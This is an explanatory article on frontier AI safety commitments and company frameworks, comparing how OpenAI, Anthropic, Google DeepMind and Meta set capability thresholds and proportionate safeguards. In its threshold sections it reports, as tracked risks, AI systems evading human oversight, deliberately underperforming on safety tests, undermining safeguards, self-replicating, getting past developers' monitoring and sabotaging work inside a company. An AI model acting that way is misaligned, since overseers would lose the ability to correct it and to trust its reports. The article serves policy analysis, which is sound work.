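# Frontier AI safety commitments and mitigation in proportion to assessed risk

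## What companies have promised and what proportionate mitigation means

Frontier AI safety commitments are public promises by AI developers to assess their most capable models for severe risks and to apply safeguards in proportion to the risks they find. The early commitments were voluntary. Seven US companies made the first promises at the White House in July 2023, and the AI developer Anthropic published a more detailed policy two months later. In May 2024, sixteen companies from six countries agreed to a common text at a summit in Seoul.

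A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, explain a medical scan and draft a contract, so its developer cannot list in advance everything customers will do with it. A model at the frontier this year may be ordinary next year, and companies' safety promises then apply to its successors.

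Severe risk means the chance of very large harm, such as mass casualties or the loss of human control over an AI system. Companies set different thresholds for it. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) set the threshold at a disaster that kills thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, with an AI model as its direct and indispensable cause. The Seoul text does not define severe risk, but ministers from 27 countries and the EU gave examples in a separate statement on the summit's last day. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, mentions two: help for malicious actors who want chemical or biological weapons, and an AI system's ability to evade human oversight. Biased answers and misinformation also do harm, but companies mostly handle them under other policies.

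A safeguard, or mitigation, is any measure that reduces the likelihood or size of such harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and run separate programs that screen conversations for signs of misuse. They also protect the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters. Developers can also limit access to vetted customers or delay a model's release. A model's unmitigated risk is the risk it would pose without any safeguards, and its residual risk is the risk that remains with them in place.

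A company's safety framework sets out how it assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed scientific review, if-then commitments are a key part of these frameworks. Under such a commitment, the company applies specified safeguards if a model shows a specified ability. Companies commonly test a model's capabilities before adding safeguards. Afterwards, they analyse the residual risk or write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a specified use.

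### Safeguards that rise and fall with the risk

Proportionate mitigation is the principle that the strength of safeguards should rise and fall with the assessed risk. Without it, a developer can release a model that would help a small group produce a pathogen, protected no better than a homework helper, and people may die. A developer can also apply the filters, vetting and delays that the dangerous model needed to the homework helper. Biologists then get refusals to routine questions, customers wait, and security staff spend months protecting a model that nobody had reason to steal.

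Anthropic states the principle more plainly than most companies. Its October 2024 announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, uses the phrase "proportional protection" to mean that safeguards should scale with potential risks. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), safeguards in proportion to "the nature and extent" of a model's risks let the company concentrate its strictest measures on the most dangerous models and leave more freedom for the rest, without needlessly slowing progress.

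Proportionate mitigation depends on both the extent and the nature of the risk. Extent matters because a larger risk calls for more protection. Nature matters because each safeguard works only against certain ways of causing harm, so a company could spend a great deal on safeguards and still have the wrong ones. For example, securing a model's weights against theft doesn't stop a paying customer from asking the model for help with a weapon. A filter on the model's answers is meant for that case, but it doesn't stop a thief who already has the weights.

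Under proportionate mitigation, the level of risk a company accepts stays fixed, and the safeguards required depend on the model's unmitigated risk. Suppose a company will accept a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that a model contributes to a mass-casualty attack. If the unmitigated chance is 1 in 1,000, the safeguards must remove 99 per cent of the risk. If it is 1 in 10,000, they must remove 90 per cent, and if it is 1 in a million, the company can release the model without special safeguards. In practice, companies have seldom had such probabilities, and Anthropic's early policies rely on described levels of ability instead.

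Too little mitigation is the more serious error because it may lead to deaths on a large scale, while needless restriction loses money, time and useful work. Those losses still matter, and they grow with capability because, as Anthropic pointed out in 2023, the more dangerous models are also likely to be the more beneficial ones and may even help prevent catastrophes. Where the evidence is unclear, Anthropic's 2025 policy leans towards protection by treating a model as having crossed a threshold if the company cannot show that it is far enough below it.

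Anthropic itself chose laboratory biosafety as the parallel. Laboratories in the United States work at one of four biosafety levels, each of which adds practices, equipment and building features to the level below. The lowest level covers teaching laboratories that grow harmless bacteria, and the highest covers facilities that study the deadliest viruses. According to the trade publication Lab Manager, the level depends on a risk assessment rather than on the organism alone, so the same organism may call for different levels depending on the procedure, volume and concentration. The CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the national guidance, makes risk assessment its core principle. It is advisory and has no regulatory force of its own, and in this respect it resembles the AI commitments.

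The comparison with biosafety fails in one important way, because biosafety officers at the top level deal with pathogens that exist and that microbiologists have studied. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that its own higher levels referred to systems nobody had yet built. It therefore defined only the level of its current models and the next one up, and promised to define each further level before training its first model at the level below. Assessing a frontier model is partly forecasting, so both errors are easier to make than when assessing a known virus.

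### The promises of 2023

The first set of commitments did not call for mitigation in proportion to risk. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments that the Biden administration had brokered. Their text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), begins with red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside a company try to elicit dangerous behaviour from a model. The testers were to give particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, a model's use of tools and control of physical systems, its capacity to copy itself, and bias.

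In the other seven undertakings the companies agreed

- to work towards sharing information on risks, and on attempts to get round safeguards, with each other and with governments;
- to protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders;
- to reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
- to develop watermarks or similar means of showing that AI produced a sound or an image;
- to report publicly on the abilities and limits of significant new models;
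- to give priority to research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
- to build AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer.

Eight more companies joined the voluntary commitments on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

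Where an undertaking mentioned particular models, it applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Within that group, the eight undertakings did not distinguish between a slightly better chatbot and a model that could design weapons. The companies promised to test and to publish, but none of the undertakings covered what they would do if testers found something alarming.

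A week after the second group signed, Anthropic filled that gap for itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and drew on work by the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the model evaluation group now called METR. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on biosafety levels. The lowest level, which includes chess programs and language models from 2018, requires no safety measures. Claude 2, then the company's best model, was at the second level. Anthropic had just promised at the White House to guard model weights and publish reports, and those promises covered much of what the second level required. Higher levels required much stronger security and misuse prevention. Anthropic also committed to pause the training of more capable models, or delay their release, if it became able to build them before it could meet the safety requirements of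 their level.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments made the general shape of that company policy into something like an industry norm. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, the follow-up to a first summit at Bletchley Park the previous November. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. The text, archived online as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered commitments. The first five cover risk management, the sixth covers accountability, and the last two cover transparency.

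Under Commitment I, companies agree to assess the risks of a frontier model across its whole life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They agree to consider what the model can do, the context in which they develop and deploy it, and how well their safeguards work against foreseeable use and misuse. They should also consider, again "as appropriate", results from outside evaluators and from the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters. The text includes no test for when these steps are appropriate.

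Under Commitment II, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, then checks whether a model has reached them and how close it has come. The company should seek advice on its thresholds from trusted actors, keep them in line with international agreements that its home government has joined, explain how it chose them and give specific examples of intolerable situations. The text contains no common threshold and no figure. A company may define its own thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the deployment setting or other factors, provided that it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed them.

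Under commitment III, companies explain how they will choose and apply mitigations to keep risks within the thresholds. Its two examples are changes to the model's behaviour, which address misuse by customers, and strong security for unreleased weights, which addresses theft.

Commitment IV is the strongest of the eight. Companies set out in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and they agree to continue developing and deploying it only if they assess that the residual risk would stay below that threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all. Covering development makes this much stronger than a promise about products, because a model that stays on a company's own servers can still do damage if somebody steals it or if it acts outside the company's control. A company that keeps its word would have to stop before such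 a model exists. The promise is weakened, however, because the company itself sets the threshold and judges whether the residual risk is below it.

Commitments II and IV also use the threshold differently. In II, it applies to risk before mitigation, since the risk is intolerable only "unless adequately mitigated". In IV, it limits the risk that remains after mitigation. A company that works with probabilities can use one number for both purposes. But if a company defines its thresholds by capability, safeguards may not bring a model back below them, because a filter does not remove the model's ability to explain how to make a nerve agent. Such a company needs a further standard for when its safeguards are adequate, which the Seoul text does not supply.

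In commitment V, companies agree to keep investing in their ability to assess risks, set thresholds, monitor whether mitigations are still adequate and add more when they are not. They also agree to contribute to emerging best practice and international standards and to take account of them. In commitment VI, they agree to adhere to the first five commitments, with internal governance, named roles and sufficient resources.

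Under Commitment VII, a company publicly discloses how it carries out the first six commitments. It may withhold information that would increase risk, or sensitive commercial information where disclosure would do harm "disproportionate to the societal benefit". It should still share the more detailed information with trusted actors, including its home government, as appropriate. Under Commitment VIII, the company explains how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of its framework and its adherence to that framework. A company could satisfy that wording by stating that outsiders take no part.

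The Seoul signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices that repeats the eight White House commitments of 2023, from red-teaming to using AI to help address the world's greatest challenges. Companies that had signed in 2023 were therefore renewing old promises as well as making new ones.

The word "disproportionate" in commitment VII is the only reference to proportion in the text, and it concerns disclosure. But commitments II to IV imply proportionate safeguards, as in the invented example above. If residual risk has to stay under a fixed ceiling, a model with a higher unmitigated risk needs stronger mitigation. The ceiling guards only against too little mitigation. A signatory could heavily restrict a harmless model without breaching the Seoul text, and a signatory whose model is just under the ceiling has no duty to reduce the risk further. The concern about needless burdens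 came from the companies' own frameworks. Anthropic presents its 2025 policy, which explicitly refers to proportion, as helping to satisfy both the White House and the Seoul commitments.

The first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows an update on 7 February 2025 that added signatories. The news service MLex (2025) identified the four new signatories, which brought the total to twenty, as the chipmaker Nvidia, the start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai.

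### From Paris to Dumfries House

The newcomers joined just before the deadline, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) gives as the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* reports that at the summit Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 released new frameworks, Google DeepMind revised its existing one, and OpenAI reported on its progress. Other signatories missed the deadline, and as of November 2025 eight of the twenty had still not published a framework as promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* also describes a parallel Chinese initiative in which 17 developers adopted their own voluntary commitments, including commitments to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and to manage risk throughout development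 and deployment.

On 29 September 2026, six US companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The Dumfries House Principles followed on 4 December. They are named after the Scottish house where King Charles III met AI leaders in September, and they came from confidential discussions that the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, ran over the following months. The ten principles are much broader than the Seoul text. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes AI as an essential engine of human progress. It says AI should serve people and the environment, remain under human accountability, and create opportunities in work and education,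 and that its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly. AsiaOne's *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the technology should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and that people should remain responsible for the most consequential decisions.

One of the Ditchley Foundation's principles, that prudence at the frontier is common sense, directly concerns frontier risk. It is consistent with the Seoul commitments, but it would be hard to show that a company had broken it. The foundation says the principles are meant to frame values and limits against which people can judge their choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system.

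It is unclear who, if anyone, has signed. The foundation mentions participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls several of the same firms signatories, citing the BBC, but Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the document has no list of signatories. This may not matter much for a statement of values, but it would matter if somebody later wanted to hold a particular company to it.

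### What "voluntary" means

A voluntary commitment is not required by law and carries no penalty of its own if the company breaks it. The 2023 and 2024 texts set up no court, inspector or fine. When the White House announced the first commitments, the Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some of them called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. At Seoul, the companies promised to explain what role outsiders play, but did not promise to give them the power to rule on a breach.

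A company can usually change a voluntary promise. Under the Seoul text, approaches "may evolve", but signatories then owe the public an update with reasons. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and the company's public log records changes that strengthened its commitments and others that weakened them. In April 2026, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from its management, the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers for its risk reports. In May 2025, however, it amended a footnote so that its third-level security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Previously, the only insiders excluded were highly sophisticated ones working under a state's control. Such an edit reduces the company's obligations without breaching them, though the public log lets readers see the change.

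Voluntary promises can still have legal consequences. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, and the states have nearly identical powers. In *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* (2023), the law firm Kelley Drye explains how these powers might apply to the White House commitments. The firm reasons that a company that breaks a public promise may have misled consumers, even if nobody required it to make one. The FTC has brought many such cases against firms that falsely claimed to follow the rules of two voluntary schemes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. The agency considers the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary person, so a careful qualifier may not protect the company.

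The legal risk to developers is uncertain. The argument for it is a law firm's reading of the statute, and it has clear limits. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation that favours light regulation, liability ordinarily requires a material statement, omission or promise that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. A pledge to test models before release, or to publish their limitations, could meet that standard, and Kelley Drye considers both specific enough to act on. It would be much harder to prove that a developer had broken a pledge to "prioritize" research. Another limit is that deception law protects people who relied on a statement when they chose a product, and the victims of an attack with an AI-designed pathogen may never have heard of the developer.

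The same law may give companies a reason to be vague, because regulators can check a company against the exact thresholds and safeguards it publishes, but not against a promise to be prudent. The Seoul commitments, by contrast, call for explicit processes and specific examples, but they let each company decide how specific to be.

A developer that breaks its commitments therefore faces mostly non-legal risks. Customers, employees and investors may trust it less, and governments may conclude that promises are not enough. The 2023 White House text already described the commitments as only a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to stay in effect until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

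## Capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards

Most companies with a safety framework make their promises specific with if-then rules. If a model has a described ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before deploying the model or developing it further. For example, if a model could guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, its developer would need filters to keep ordinary users from getting that help and security to prevent theft of the model's weights.

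To set a capability threshold, a company starts with a threat model, which describes how someone could use an AI model to cause severe harm, or how the model could cause it by itself. The company then defines the threshold as the ability a model would need for that harm to occur. It also specifies the safeguards required at the threshold and when they must be ready, which may be before public release, before heavy use inside the company, or before training continues. If the safeguards are not ready by then, the company does not proceed with that step.

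Capability thresholds use a model's abilities as a proxy for risk because a company can test them. Staff can check whether a model gives correct advice on growing a bacterium, but they cannot count the people who would use that advice to kill, and the probability of an attack depends on both. Thresholds also make a company think about safeguards while caution is easier, before it has a finished model and a launch date.

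Some frameworks contain only part of the rule. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve include deployment safeguards and eleven include security for model weights, but only nine have capability thresholds. Naver, Cohere and Nvidia have none. Nine companies set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Only six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) have thresholds and conditions for both kinds of halt. Amazon and xAI set conditions for stopping a release but not for stopping development, although the Seoul text covers both. These counts record only whether a framework includes an element, so vague and strict clauses count equally.

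### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) applies the rule to three "tracked categories": biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI's ability to speed up AI research. In May 2026, OpenAI published a companion document on legal requirements in California and the EU, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but said the older document was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

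OpenAI tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria. The ability must have a plausible path to causing harm, and it must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, or at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

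Five other abilities do not yet meet these criteria, and OpenAI studies them without setting thresholds: acting for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperforming on safety tests, self-replicating, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI has removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

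Each tracked category has two thresholds. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, while a model at the Critical level creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, a model is High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological agent without a human.

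The cybersecurity thresholds depend on how much of an attack the model can carry out and how well defended the target is. A model reaches the High threshold if it can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and execute new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

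For self-improvement, OpenAI rates a model High if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It rates a model Critical if the model is a superhuman research scientist, or if it speeds up progress to five times the 2024 pace for several months, so that a new generation of models might take four weeks.

The safeguards required at High differ by category because the routes to harm differ. All three categories require strict security, including limited access to models, multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. Biology also requires safeguards against misuse before external release. Cybersecurity requires those too, and before large-scale use inside the company it requires safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI is concerned that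 a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to work alone could get past the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk. Self-improvement requires only the security controls, though OpenAI also treats reaching High in this category as a sign that its wider safety investments must already be well advanced.

If a model reaches the Critical threshold in any of the three categories, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

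Before a covered deployment, OpenAI staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, uses the report to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the measures against each route to harm and assesses the remaining risk. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stronger measures. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, with or without the group, and the board can reverse it.

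### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, 2023 to early 2026

In 2023, Anthropic assigned each model as a whole to an AI Safety Level (ASL) and listed the measures required at that level. It loosened this link over the next two and a half years, as the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows. From October 2024, levels such as ASL-3 referred only to sets of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined which set a model needed. This let the company apply stronger safeguards to a particular ability without moving the whole model into a higher class.

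The October 2024 revision also changed the triggers. Until then, a model that could replicate itself and survive without human help would have needed ASL-3 protection. Anthropic concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify such protection but should prompt further testing. It added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. It also replaced many detailed measures in the ASL-3 standard with a description of the results they should achieve.

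In practice, the most important threshold was CBRN-3, which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. In March 2025, Anthropic added CBRN-4, for models that could substantially strengthen the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. It also split its AI research threshold into a lower one, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and a higher one, for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

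Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. It reported that the model had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some test tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it was not sure the model needed the standard, but its policy allowed it to apply the standard as a precaution. The protections included classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen conversations for dangerous content, with exemptions for trusted users. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around the safeguards and tightened its security. The threshold worked as its designers intended, because the stronger safeguards were in place before anyone had shown they were necessary.

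Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and no longer defines future safeguards by level, though it still uses the name ASL-3 for protections it has in place.

### Google DeepMind's critical and tracked levels

Google DeepMind (2025) presents its framework as a way to address risks in proportion to their severity. The current version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* is 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026). Its thresholds, called critical capability levels, describe the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along one of the main foreseeable paths if nobody added safeguards. They cover cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research, and the same four kinds of weapon as Anthropic's CBRN thresholds. DeepMind's "critical" is closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical. For weapons, for example, it refers to help for people with low to medium resources.

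DeepMind divides safeguards into deployment and security measures, with different deadlines. Deployment safeguards, such as refusal training, monitoring and user verification, must reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level before external release. If a model could greatly speed up or automate AI research, they must also do so before high-risk use inside the company. Further development can proceed without meeting these conditions, but security measures apply during development because someone could steal a model long before its release. DeepMind recommends a security level for each critical capability level, but it may decide that a lower one is adequate, for example because other developers protect similar models no better.

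In April 2026, DeepMind added lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, in two fields. In the weapons field, the new level covers models whose help creates a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm. The other new level covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that DeepMind cannot rule out that they will significantly undermine human control. The company assesses the residual risk of models at either level, but requires a safety case only at the critical levels. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels and the stronger security standard but criticises the thin governance section and the framework's continued reliance on internal judgement.

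### Meta's outcomes

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, starts with the catastrophic outcomes Meta wants to prevent and lists threat scenarios that could lead to each. It names three outcomes for chemical and biological weapons. The first is the spread of known, medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill, and its scenarios involve small groups learning to carry out complex laboratory work. The second is highly skilled groups obtaining a high-impact biological weapon equivalent to a known agent, either by scaling up production or by improving a weaker agent. The third is the development of a high-impact weapon with new properties.

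Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios. If a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, it will stop development. The high and moderate thresholds depend on how much the model helps someone towards carrying out a scenario.

This design ties the threshold closely to the harm. A model might answer every question in a virology exam and still fall short of Meta's threshold, because its answers would not get a small group through the laboratory work. But it is harder to establish that a model has crossed such a threshold, because Meta has to judge how the model's advice would lead to a weapon and whether the attackers could have succeeded without it. At the other extreme, xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. Outsiders can check a score easily, but it is weak evidence of danger unless the benchmark resembles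 what an attacker would need.

The word "uniquely" could also make Meta's threshold shift over time. If search tools or rival models improve, a new model may no longer be unique in what it enables, even though it could do just as much damage. OpenAI avoids this at its High threshold for biology by comparing models with the tools available in 2021, and DeepMind compares them with a world without generative AI. Because these baselines are fixed, a dangerous ability still counts after it becomes common.

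### The rules for biological weapons compared

The table shows what each company's rule requires for biological weapons. The Anthropic and DeepMind thresholds also cover other weapons of mass destruction.

| Company and threshold | Trigger | Safeguards due | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Meaningful help for a person with basic technical training to make a known weapon | Strict security; safeguards against misuse | Security during development; misuse safeguards before external release |
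| OpenAI, Critical | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new agent, or the model can complete the whole process without a human | None specified; halt development until they are | During development |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3, as of May 2025 | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain weapons and deploy them | ASL-3 security and deployment standards | Security once Anthropic cannot rule out the ability; deployment standard before release |
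| Anthropic, July 2026 | Similar help with chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | ASL-3 protections or better | Continuously |
| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Help for low- to medium-resourced actors that creates a material risk of significant harm | Deployment safeguards that make the residual risk acceptable; adequate security | Deployment safeguards before external release; security also for further development |
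| Google DeepMind, critical level | Help for the same actors that adds expected harm on a severe scale | As above, with a safety case and a recommended security level of 2+ | As above |
| Meta, critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario that could lead to catastrophe | Mitigation; otherwise, stop development | During development |

OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind set their main threshold at about the same point, where a model gives real help to people without expert skills or large resources. Microsoft uses four levels. It rates help for a person with a science education as high, and a significantly lower barrier for someone with little skill as critical. A headline that a model has reached a "critical" level therefore means little unless it names the company.

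The companies differ more on when safeguards must be in place. OpenAI and Meta would stop development at their highest threshold, whereas DeepMind allows development to continue as long as it considers the security adequate. Filters against misuse are not needed until customers have access, but protections against theft of the model and sabotage by it are needed earlier.

### Coarse steps

On paper, developers use thresholds to sort models into groups and treat all models in a group alike. OpenAI's High group in biology ranges from a model that gives a novice some meaningful help with a known agent to one that falls just short of helping an expert design a new agent. DeepMind has only one critical level for weapons, so a model that could help design a new plague is in the same group as one that could explain an existing plague.

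An invented example shows how a single threshold can leave too much risk. Suppose again that a company accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack, and that its standard safeguards remove 95 per cent of the risk from every model above its threshold. A model just above the threshold poses an unmitigated risk of 1 in 10,000, which the safeguards reduce to 1 in 200,000, half of what the company accepts. A much more capable model poses an unmitigated risk of 1 in 500, which the same safeguards reduce to 1 in 10,000, ten times what the company accepts. A model just below the threshold gets no special safeguards, so its risk stays at 1 in 12,500, sixteen times that of the slightly more capable first model with its safeguards.

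The company could lower its threshold to the point where a model without safeguards poses the most risk the company accepts. No unprotected model would then exceed that risk, but models just above the threshold would need the full set of filters and checks, a needless burden that proportionate mitigation should avoid. The other remedy is to add intermediate thresholds, as DeepMind did with its tracked levels.

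In practice, the steps are less rigid than the example suggests. OpenAI's advisory group considers how capable a model is when it judges whether the safeguards are enough, so it can require stronger safeguards for a model near the top of the High category. DeepMind considers how widely it will deploy a model and how often people have tried to misuse comparable models. Both practices bring the safeguards closer to the actual risk, but they also make the rule depend more on judgement and less on the threshold.

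More capability levels would not necessarily help. OpenAI removed its low and medium levels in 2025 because they had played no part in its decisions. A level narrower than the tests' margin of error would add a rule without giving staff reliable information about the model. Two or three levels may be as many as current testing can support, provided that the safeguards for each level are strong enough for the most capable model in it.

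### Safeguards left for later

The "then" half of the rule is weakest at the highest level, where mistakes would do the most harm. By default, OpenAI must halt, which is stricter than requiring a list of safeguards that might prove inadequate. But OpenAI can end the halt by writing the missing standard itself, while it has a valuable model waiting. In 2025, it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still promised that update. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model, and *Path to Astra* (2026) both described the safeguards for that level and declared them sufficient.

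At the High threshold, OpenAI requires a list of security practices, but it offers its measures against misuse and misalignment only as illustrations and warns readers not to treat them as a definitive checklist. These measures include refusal training, monitoring and identity checks, along with possible ways to test each. The binding requirement is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI gives no figure for the remaining risk and no level of confidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, praises the second version's more sensible structure but concludes that, without a stated level of assurance, it is not much of a commitment. That judgement seems fair for the misuse safeguards, but it is too harsh for the security controls, which an auditor could check one by one.

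The other companies have also avoided fixing every safeguard or test in advance. DeepMind may wait until a model reaches a capability level to choose specific safeguards, because it cannot always foresee which will be suitable. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It said that thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels and that the commitment added needless complexity. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 two months later. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article first published in the newsletter Obsolete, accuses the company of releasing a model it had classified as risky without meeting requirements it had promised to meet.

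A company can commit years ahead to what its safeguards must achieve and choose the technology later. It could state, for example, that a well-funded criminal group must not be able to steal the weights, or that a novice must not be able to get round the filters in a month of trying. Anthropic found that specific methods went out of date as research advanced, and it now considers fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid. A company that had to follow a list from 2023 might spend money on measures that no longer work. Anthropic moved toward specifying results instead with its ASL-3 standard in 2024.

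### Security and the attackers it assumes

Companies' security standards come closest to stating what safeguards should achieve, because they specify which attackers the safeguards should stop. DeepMind uses a scale from RAND, a US research institute, on which higher levels protect against more capable attackers. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, it recommends level 2+, which adds protections against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's second level. These additions include background checks on staff with sensitive access and exercises that simulate advanced hackers. DeepMind recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that could do the work of any team at Google that improves AI.

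DeepMind explains the lower levels by asking who would steal the model and what they would gain. Those who would get the most help with weapons have few resources, so they are unlikely to be skilled thieves. Powerful states might want a model that excels at cyberattacks, but defenders could use automation too. DeepMind concludes that stronger security would probably not justify the harm to innovation. This reasoning matches mitigation to the nature of a risk as well as its size. Its weakness is that it assumes the thief and the eventual attacker are the same. A criminal gang might steal a model to sell it, and copies could then reach people who could not have stolen it themselves.

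Anthropic used a similar argument on 14 May 2025, when it decided that its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. For weapons, it reasoned that the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests, is more likely to cause this than theft is, and the relatively few employees who could steal the model do not change the risk much. For automated AI research, Anthropic saw the main danger in AI systems that sabotage work inside the company, which does not require theft.

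Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The obvious objection is that it eased a requirement just before the requirement applied. If the company's security did not meet the earlier standard, then Anthropic changed the standard to fit its safeguards, and the threshold failed its first real test. Anthropic may instead have met the earlier standard but considered it too expensive to maintain. The change log explains why the company thought the new standard was sufficient, but not why it made the change then or whether it had met the old standard. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which happened, and a company that wants credit for its thresholds should tell them.

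The change may also be larger than the word "sophisticated" suggests. Anthropic's 2025 policy applies the word to any employee with access to systems that process model weights, which could include many of its technical staff. The standard still had to stop organised cybercriminals, but they often break in by taking over an employee's account. Security that is weak against an employee with that access may also be weak against a hacker who has stolen the employee's password.

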